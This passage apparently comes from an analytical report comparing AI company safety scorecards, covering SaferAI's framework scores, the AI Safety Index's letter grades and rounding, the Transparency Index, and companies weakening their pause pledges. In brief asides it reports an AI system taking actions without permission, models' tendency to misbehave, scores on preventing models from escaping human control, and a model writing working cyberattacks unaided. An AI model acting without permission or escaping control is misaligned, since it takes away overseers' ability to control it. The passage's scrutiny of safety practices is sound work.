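The policies have low totals but include some quite strong passages. Amazon spends almost three pages on how it protects its models from theft, including the encryption standards it uses, and scores 74% for those measures. xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scores zero. Naver, second from last overall, gets 90% for giving its board or a risk committee the final decision.

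Ten of the 12 companies score at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They disclose much less about who could challenge that decision. Seven score zero on internal audit, and eight score zero on having a senior executive who oversees risk but isn't responsible for taking it. Nine score zero on looking for risks outside the categories they already track. The median score is 6% for processes to keep a model from escaping human control.

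Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on the weights given to the four dimensions. OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis, while Anthropic scores higher on treatment and governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the difference equally, OpenAI would come first.

Small changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret. SaferAI had already released scores on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35% and Meta 22%, each one point higher than in the revised study. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) adds that Meta had risen from 14% the year before. Part of that rise is probably real, since Meta published its framework in February 2025, but SaferAI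 had also changed which documents it counted.

### What the 54% means

A company that matched the highest score among the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54% overall under the usual weights, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues call this the peer ceiling.

SaferAI scores decision-making on four equally weighted criteria. Microsoft has the best score for naming who is responsible for each risk (75%), G42 for its management risk committee (90%), and Nvidia for its emergency procedures (75%). Six companies share the best score for decision protocols (75%). These four best scores average 79%, but no company scored more than 54% on decision-making overall.

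The ceiling is useful for answering companies that call stronger promises impractical. Excluding G42's scores would lower it only to about 52%.

Still, I wouldn't assume that any company could reach 54% by copying provisions from other companies' policies. A provision that suits one company might not suit another, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make promises, since they face less pressure to carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading developers. The method also takes the highest of 12 judgements on each criterion, so scoring one company too generously on a single criterion can raise the ceiling.

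### When companies rewrite their promises

Because SaferAI scores the text of a policy, its scores can reflect what a revision removed. Google DeepMind lost points for two changes in its third framework. The second framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the third refers only to "historical rates". The third framework also replaced the names of three internal councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function".

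Anthropic and xAI also revised their policies close to model releases. One week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed the standard the model had to meet for protection against insiders. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft before publishing the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

Companies may have good reasons for such changes, for instance if a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing. But without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a change fixes a mistake or weakens the policy. Anthropic explained its reasons at length in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The study's scores apply to Anthropic's policy before that change.

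Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that, by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. On SaferAI's pause criterion, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each scored 50%, which added about 1.6 points out of 100 to their totals. Google DeepMind had scored 10%, which added 0.3 points. A company could therefore abandon what many readers would consider the most important promise in its framework and lose less than two points, unless the revision also weakened other passages.

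### Limits of the method

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their method, which is that it scores whether a company makes a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. xAI scores 75% for promising to report publicly on its risks, even though it released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The scores can also understate a company's safety practices if it does more than it writes down. California's SB 53, which allows fines for companies that break their own frameworks, may narrow the gap between promise and practice, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

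The scorers also cannot tell whether the promised process is any good. A company can define its capability thresholds precisely but set them so high that a dangerous model would fall below them. It can also commit to an outside audit but hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

The scores also involve more judgement than the yes-or-no items of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Nobody produced a second, independent set of scores, so there is no agreement rate like the index's 89.4%. On the pause criterion, for example, OpenAI and xAI both score 50%, although OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI lost credit for saying nothing about withdrawing a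 model already in use, but the equal scores are still odd because the method is supposed to mark down discretionary language.

The published ratings also contain errors. Naver scores 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria about risk indicators, but its subtotal for them is 15%, when a weighted average of those scores can't exceed 10%. The summary of Google DeepMind's strengths lists councils that the company's latest framework no longer names. Both errors are probably left over from earlier rounds of scoring. The one in Naver's subtotal changes its total by only about half a point, but it's another reason to ignore the difference between a score of 33% and one of 34%.

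### A yardstick from older industries

It may seem unfair to hold AI companies to the standards of nuclear power and aviation, because those industries developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents. An engineer can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of many valves, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks. Even so, to meet one criterion, companies must state their tolerance for every risk as a number for severity multiplied by a number for probability, and all 12 score zero on it.

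Stelling and colleagues reply that low scores may be natural for such a young field, and that they deliberately set an aspirational benchmark to show how far companies are from what regulators, investors and the public might expect of a dangerous industry. They also argue that AI companies have less room to learn from accidents, because some possible harms are irreversible and capabilities can improve faster than safeguards. On this view, the lack of a track record makes written plans more important.

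I find this convincing for governance. Setting up a risk committee or an internal audit department requires no scientific breakthrough, and banks have long had both. The scores also support it, with a peer ceiling of 75% for governance against a median of 20%. For risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the necessary methods may not exist yet, so a low score there is less informative about the company.

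How much vague, changeable wording matters also depends on what a framework is for. Such wording is understandable if a company uses its framework mainly to work out how to manage new risks, and firm rules written too early could even distort its judgement. It is a serious defect if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to its framework. Stelling and colleagues don't say which purpose should take priority, but they think current frameworks suit the first better.

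### Scoring conduct instead

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, scored companies' conduct under the White House commitments. They took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the commitments. For example, they turned the promise to study risks to society into four questions, including whether the company supports its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, all with at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. This may partly explain Apple's result, since it signed a year after OpenAI and only five months before the search for evidence ended.

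OpenAI's scores of 83% for conduct and 33% for its framework are based on different standards, so they do not show that the company does more than it promises. Wang and colleagues measured OpenAI against fairly loose commitments it had accepted, and gave full credit once the evidence was sufficient. SaferAI measured it against an ideal taken from other industries and gave partial credit for partial answers. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon show a similar gap, with at least 60% on the White House commitments and about 20% from SaferAI.

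Wang and colleagues also judged companies' conduct by the companies' own accounts. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that companies would control their own scores. That is fair to the companies, but a journalist's evidence that a company had broken a promise would not have lowered its score. A company could also score well for things it would have done without any commitment, so Wang and colleagues want signatories to report what they changed.

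Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by looking for evidence that companies kept each promise in all 12 frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest similar future work, using reports on individual models, case studies and interviews.

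## How the AI Safety Index turns expert judgement into letter grades

The AI Safety Index grades companies on both their promises and their conduct. A company's grade depends on its safety framework, test results, lobbying, military work and treatment of employees who raise concerns. Any formula for combining these would involve many arbitrary choices, so the Future of Life Institute leaves the choices to a panel of outside experts. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and the experts read it and assign letter grades.

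For the Summer 2026 edition, which came out in July, the panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

### From evidence to grades

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably part of why it added Mistral, the only newcomer. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

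Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and sorted it by domain into grading sheets. For each indicator, a sheet explains what the indicator covers, why it matters and what staff found about each company. Staff preferred companies' own documents but also used investigative journalism, so a newspaper investigation can lower a company's score, which it could not do in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

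The sheets on safety frameworks use SaferAI's criteria and draw on its evidence, but the panel does its own grading. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, while the panel gave a later version a B-, so the panel seems to set a lower standard for a good policy. Reviewers also get background on Chinese regulation and on relevant American and European rules, and may use it as they see fit.

The 2026 panel had seven members. Five are professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the field's standard textbook. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, from A+ to F. The grading sheets describe the standard for each grade, so all nine companies could in principle get the same one.

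Within a domain, reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Military use of AI became an indicator in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on it. But the reviewers explicitly weighed it only when grading Anthropic.

Reviewers can explain their grades in writing, and the institute quotes some of these comments without names. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose a C or that half chose a B and half a D. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, publishes how often its two scorers agreed.

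### Working out Anthropic's score

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the grades from the reviewers who marked that domain. Its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

Here are Anthropic's published grades for Summer 2026:

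| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | SaferAI's four dimensions | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | 1.3 |
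| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and risks, voluntary codes, stance on regulation | B+ | 3.3 |

The average of the six values is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

but the institute published a score of 2.66.

The difference almost certainly comes from rounding. In its Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed some domain scores next to the letters. OpenAI scored 2.2 for Risk Assessment and got a C (2.0), although a C+ (2.3) was closer. The institute evidently rounds scores down to the next letter grade. If three reviewers choose a B, a B- and a C+, their average is 2.67, which is below the 2.7 needed for a B-, so the published grade is a C+.

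The overall score uses the domain scores before rounding, so it includes the fractions that the letters leave out. For Anthropic, these fractions add up to about 0.66 across the six domains, or 0.11 per domain. All nine companies' overall scores are higher than the average of their letter grades, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, we would expect some overall scores to be lower than that average.

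The institute also rounds overall grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, as were its scores in both 2025 editions. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given it a B- each time, and headlines that no company did better than a C+ would have been wrong.

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Under the rounding rule, the grade should be a C.

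One reviewer could cause a drop of 0.03. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers for each domain. If exactly three grade a domain and one of them gives OpenAI a C- instead of a C+, the company's overall score falls by (0.6 / 3) / 6 = 0.033. Two of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers were not on the 2026 panel, which had one new reviewer. So OpenAI could have lost its overall C+ without doing anything differently.

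An F can also stand for a score above zero. Mistral failed five domains and got a D- in the sixth, but its overall score was 0.33, which is too high for five zeros and a D-. At least one reviewer must have given Mistral a passing grade in a domain where its final grade was an F.

### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, in December 2024. The table takes its 2024 grades from United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* and from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The article gives only an upper limit for the grade of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

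| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98), new | D- (0.87) |
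| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37), new | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33), new |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | First set | 33, after a revision | 35 (2 dropped, 4 added) | 37 (2 added) |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

No Winter 2026 edition had appeared by 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition. The institute published its earlier winter editions on 11 December 2024 and 2 December 2025, so another may still come in December.

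Anthropic has led every edition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the next two places in the last three editions. The ranks below them mean less. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and Meta, in sixth, was 0.07 points behind xAI in fourth.

The average for the seven companies that appear in all of the last three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. The institute was also changing its method and its panel, so these figures are not good evidence of half a year of progress followed by half a year of decline.

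The clearest example is DeepSeek, whose scores probably changed much more over the year than its safety practices did. Its grade for Risk Assessment went from F to D and back to F within a year, and its overall score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half. In Winter 2025 the institute began to brief reviewers on Chinese regulation, which requires companies to report incidents and label AI-generated content, and the scores of both DeepSeek and Z.ai rose. Reviewers were briefed on it in 2026 too, but both scores fell again.

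Anthropic's steady total is misleading in a different way, because its grade changed in every domain between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. It went up in four domains and down in two, from a B to a C+ for Risk Assessment and from an A- to a B+ for Information Sharing. By then the company had stopped running human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. In Summer 2025 Anthropic was the only company to run such a trial on its flagship model, and a year later no company did.

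Existential Safety has been the weakest domain in each of the last three editions. The text of the 2026 report says no company scored above a C- in this domain, but the highest grade in its table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers found that even these two companies had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people, and that they earned their grades largely through research and support for outside researchers.

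One reviewer also doubted whether the research would be enough. Companies put much of their hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but the reviewer objected that detecting a dangerous intention does not stop a model from acting on it. That is true, though the action is hard to prevent if the company hasn't detected the intention.

Russell asks for much more than research. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him as wanting proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. He says companies admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and can't justify those numbers. If other reviewers think like Russell, companies will probably keep getting Ds and Fs in this domain for years, since nobody yet knows how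 to calculate such a risk reliably.

### What the survey brings out

Besides whistleblowing, the institute's survey covers how outsiders test a company's models before release and how the company uses new models internally. In 2026 the institute added questions about the testers' ties to the company, such as whether the company pays them.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
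| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed companies for the 2024 edition and printed the responses in an appendix. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part. xAI was probably an exception, because the institute says 2026 was the first time since the first edition that xAI had failed to answer.

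Cumming announced in December 2025 that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five was the most that had ever answered the survey, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, as OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had answered the previous one. In 2026 the number stayed at five while the index grew to nine companies, so the response rate fell from 63% to 56%.

Whistleblowing policies are the best evidence that the survey gets companies to disclose more. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, which it did after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs. That autumn, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their policies in the survey, and Anthropic promised to release a public version. By June 2026 Anthropic had done so, and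 Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of theirs.

Anthropic made its promise soon after the institute's advice, so the survey may have influenced it. But new laws and press coverage were pushing companies in the same direction, so the promise can't be credited to the survey alone. Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He may well know, but he is not a neutral source.

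Honest answers can count against a company. In 2026 only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its own use of a new model. Outsiders finished their tests only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. Other companies may well do the same thing as OpenAI, but they did not disclose it, so the institute could not give them the same advice. OpenAI still came first in Risk Assessment.

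Answering the survey probably makes some difference to a company's score, but the published grades don't show how much. Meta answered for the first time in 2026 and improved in four of the six domains, but it had also published a more detailed safety framework. xAI stopped answering and got worse in four domains, though reviewers also complained about large gaps in its testing. Z.ai answered both times, and its grades for Risk Assessment and Governance still fell to an F. DeepSeek lost more than half its score without having answered either time.

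### Weaker promises to pause

The panel found in 2026 that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause development. They had not all made the same change:

- Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its competitors did. Now it will only consider a pause, depending on what they do.
- OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
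- Meta has also retreated from its commitments, although the reviewers' published comments give fewer details.

Only one of the four companies' grades for Safety Frameworks fell between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, although one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind went from a C+ to a C, while OpenAI stayed at a C+. Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B-, and Meta from a D+ to a C-.

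The reviewers credited Anthropic's new framework for its outside checks and Meta's for the way it explains how its models might cause harm. Perhaps these improvements were worth more than the lost pledges. But a reader who saw only the grades would have thought that most of these companies' safety policies had held steady or improved, and would not have known that the companies had retreated from their pledges. Dropping a pause policy also makes little difference to SaferAI's scores.

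The argument for a conditional pledge is serious. If the most careful company stops while its competitors carry on, the world may be no safer, and that company loses its influence over how people build the technology. The reviewers answer that every company can make the same argument. If each will hold back only when the others do, none has to go first, and all have an excuse to match the least careful.

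Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Their conditions would require well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

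The reviewers differ somewhat on this. In statements that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, David Krueger of the University of Montreal welcomed the companies' gestures towards a joint pause but thought they were still not telling people how urgent the danger is. Russell was harsher, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

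Conditional pledges are also harder to grade. To tell whether a company has broken an unconditional promise to pause, an outsider needs to know whether its model crossed the threshold and whether the company stopped. If the promise depends on competitors, the outsider also needs to know what those competitors were doing at the time, and much of that is secret.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, rejects the comparison. It told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In a statement to Axios, it said that the index penalises open-source work. Mistral releases model weights, so its business customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is dangerous to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that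 open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a developer that releases the weights can do little to stop this. Another covers marking AI-generated content, which is also easier for a company that runs the model on its own computers. The index has no indicator for concentration of power, which the institute lists among the harms that its benchmarks miss. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which also release open models, were all in the bottom five.

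But most of the index has little to do with whether a model is open. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit without changing how it releases its models. Some of those models, such as Medium 3, aren't open anyway.

Other open developers also did better than Mistral on Current Harms, the domain that contains the indicators most unfavorable to open models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, while Mistral got an F, partly because of poor results on safety benchmarks. Openness also makes some precautions more important. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an open developer has to find the flaw before release.

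Mistral could have explained in the survey how its customers control the risks. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted the company many times and received no answer.

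## What the grades measure and what they miss

If the scorecards all measured the same quality, they would rank companies in roughly the same order, whatever scale they used. We can check this for the two published in December 2025, the third Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, which have seven companies in common.

### Comparing the rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation uses the sum of *d*², where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. The scores below come from Wan and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute, and the ranks count only the seven companies that both scored.

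| Company | Transparency Index | Rank | AI Safety Index | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.08 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.31 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1.02 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.98 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 1.17 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 16. With *n* = 7 companies, the correlation is

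1 − 6 × 16 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 96 / 336 = 0.71

The two scorecards seem to have something in common, since randomly shuffling one ranking would produce a match at least this close only about 4% of the time.

But all of the agreement comes from both scorecards putting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead of everyone else. For the other four companies alone, the correlation is −0.4, so the scorecards tend to disagree about which of them is better. Those four companies' scores on the AI Safety Index are also very close. If reviewers had graded xAI one step lower (a D instead of a D+, say) in four of the six domains, it would have come last, and the overall correlation would have been 0.93 instead of 0.71. It's better to read 0.71 as "fairly similar" than as a precise figure.

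SaferAI's ranking of safety frameworks correlates at 0.70 with the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index across the five companies both cover, and at 0.54 with the Transparency Index across six. In one case that Stelling and colleagues discuss, they put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework commits the company more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also count work such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better. Ratings of companies' environmental and social records disagree in a similar way.

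The scorecards also share some evidence, so their grades probably agree more than they would if the investigations were fully separate. The AI Safety Index panel works from SaferAI's criteria and evidence, and two of the benchmarks it consults come from the Stanford centre that runs the Transparency Index.

The correlations also don't cover IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies in Stanford's index, because neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute grades them.

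### Why xAI came both fourth and last

xAI accounts for more than half of the 16 in the calculation. On the Transparency Index, it scored nothing on 9 of the 15 main topics, including risks, safeguards built into the model, and monitoring after release. Twelve of its 14 points came from four topics: how it released the model, how the model should behave, what users may do with it, and safeguards for products built on it.

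The AI Safety Index gives much more weight to a few things that xAI had done. xAI had published a safety framework, which makes up a whole domain in that index, and received a D+ for it. Its best grade was a C for Information Sharing. This domain covers system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), voluntary commitments, public statements about extreme risks, and answers to the institute's survey, which xAI had completed. It has no indicators on training data or computing power.

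Timing may have played a part too. Stanford's graders prepared their report on xAI in May and June 2025, treating Grok 3 as the company's flagship model, and gave the company no point for risk thresholds. xAI published the final version of its framework in August, and the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until November.

### Changing the weights

The AI Safety Index gives its six domains equal weight. Existential Safety is perhaps the easiest to object to, because it covers how companies would control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and nobody has a proven way to do this. We can recalculate the Summer 2026 scores without it by multiplying the overall score by six, subtracting the Existential Safety score, and dividing by five.

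The Future of Life Institute publishes only letters for the domains and appears to round them down, so Anthropic's D+ could stand for anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7. Its overall score of 2.66 gives a total of 15.96, so its new score lies between

(15.96 − 1.7) / 5 = 2.85 and (15.96 − 1.3) / 5 = 2.93

| Company | Published score | Score without Existential Safety | Published letter | New letter |
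|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85–2.93 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40–2.48 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15–2.21 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44–1.58 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92–1.06 | D- | D- or D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.90–1.04 | D- | D- or D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | F | F or D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 | F | F |

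Leaving out this domain would hardly change the ranking, since only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart, could swap places. But it would raise Anthropic's grade to a B-, so the finding that no company did better than a C+ depends on including the domain.

The top four would also keep their order if the institute dropped any one of the other domains. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as high as Meta's. The lower places are less secure. Without Current Harms, for example, xAI could rise from seventh to fifth.

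Weights matter more in the Transparency Index. On the 22 indicators that cover risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, OpenAI scores 17, second to IBM's 21, but it ranks seventh on all 100 indicators.

On the same 22 indicators, Anthropic scores 16, Google 11 and Meta 7, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI score 2 each. Using only these indicators raises the correlation between Stanford's scores and the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index from 0.71 to about 0.85. This suggests that the two scorecards disagree partly because Stanford's also counts disclosures about data, energy and customers, which have little to do with safety.

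### The graders' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute's AI Safety Index includes indicators for whether a company has endorsed this statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute also advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety.

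These two indicators are a small part of the index. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A+ on one of them would change a company's overall score by (4.3 / 10) / 6 = 0.07. That could still change a letter grade, since Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B- in 2026.

The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend, because a company that answers gives the public new information. The case is weaker for the indicator on whether a company thinks superintelligence should be built. That view matters to anyone who fears losing control of superintelligence, but a developer could have excellent safeguards and still reject a ban. A reader who agrees with the developer cannot remove the indicator from the grade, because reviewers grade the domain as a whole.

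The institute's main safeguard is having outside experts give the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that its staff applied the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company. This protects companies against staff who want to punish a political opponent. It protects companies less against an outlook shared by the reviewers and the institute, since the institute still chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence.

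The Transparency Index has different conflicts of interest. Rishi Bommasani, who leads it, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Wan and colleagues report that companies that had signed the code, at least in part, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't. They disclose Bommasani's role, which could make this result look like an advertisement for the code, and say that the code came out too late to have affected the scores. Without IBM, the gap falls to 4.1 points.

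Kevin Klyman, another lead author, started a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finished all the scores by then, Klyman took no further part in the project, and Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. This is a reasonable safeguard, though Bommasani was a colleague on the same project. Google's score fell by six points that year, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

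The AI agent that helped the graders search for evidence on Anthropic ran on Anthropic's own Claude. People decided the scores, but they could review only documents that they or the agent had found.

SaferAI has the most direct conflict of interest, because it helped write G42's framework and then scored it. But readers can at least check G42's scores against the quotations and reasoning that SaferAI publishes.

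### Why a high grade doesn't mean a safe model

A grade measures a company's precautions, but whether those precautions are enough depends on how dangerous its models are. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in Summer 2026, but they also make some of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

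In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. A C+ company with a model like Mythos could easily pose a greater cyberattack risk than an F company whose models can barely write an attack. None of the scorecards adjusts its grades for this difference in capability.

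Graders also have to take companies' word for much of what they score. Outside testing is of limited help because OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and the institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

One reviewer suspected companies of "safety-washing", or marketing their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. A ranking could make this worse, because the company in first place can advertise its position even if every reviewer thinks its safeguards are inadequate.

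Disclosing a worrying test result doesn't lower a company's score in Stanford's index, which counts only disclosure, but the AI Safety Index panel can mark the company down for the result. Wan and colleagues add that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits from customers whom their models have harmed. A company that never ran the test has no bad result to disclose, though it may lose credit for the missing test.

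Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud fell short of the companies' own policies, citing journalists' reports and employees' complaints. There were no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others gave some weight to the clean record. But a company can have a clean record because it treats its employees well or because nobody there has dared to complain.

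Saying nothing did not help in this case, since all three companies got an F for Governance and Accountability. Reviewers can also give companies credit for candour. They credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which an AI system took actions without permission, and praised it for being more open than similar companies about its models' tendency to misbehave.

### Comparing Chinese and Western companies

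Western companies, at least until recently, mostly described their safety practices in voluntary public policies. Chinese companies face more binding rules, including requirements to register algorithms with the authorities, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. Some of these steps involve only the regulator, so a company could comply fully and still publish little for a grader to read.

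The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this with its briefing on the Chinese rules that apply to each domain. The briefing separates national laws, local rules, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how binding each is. A voluntary standard can be almost compulsory in practice. One standard for generative AI sets out the method companies use for a security assessment that the law requires. Breaking the national rules can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover.

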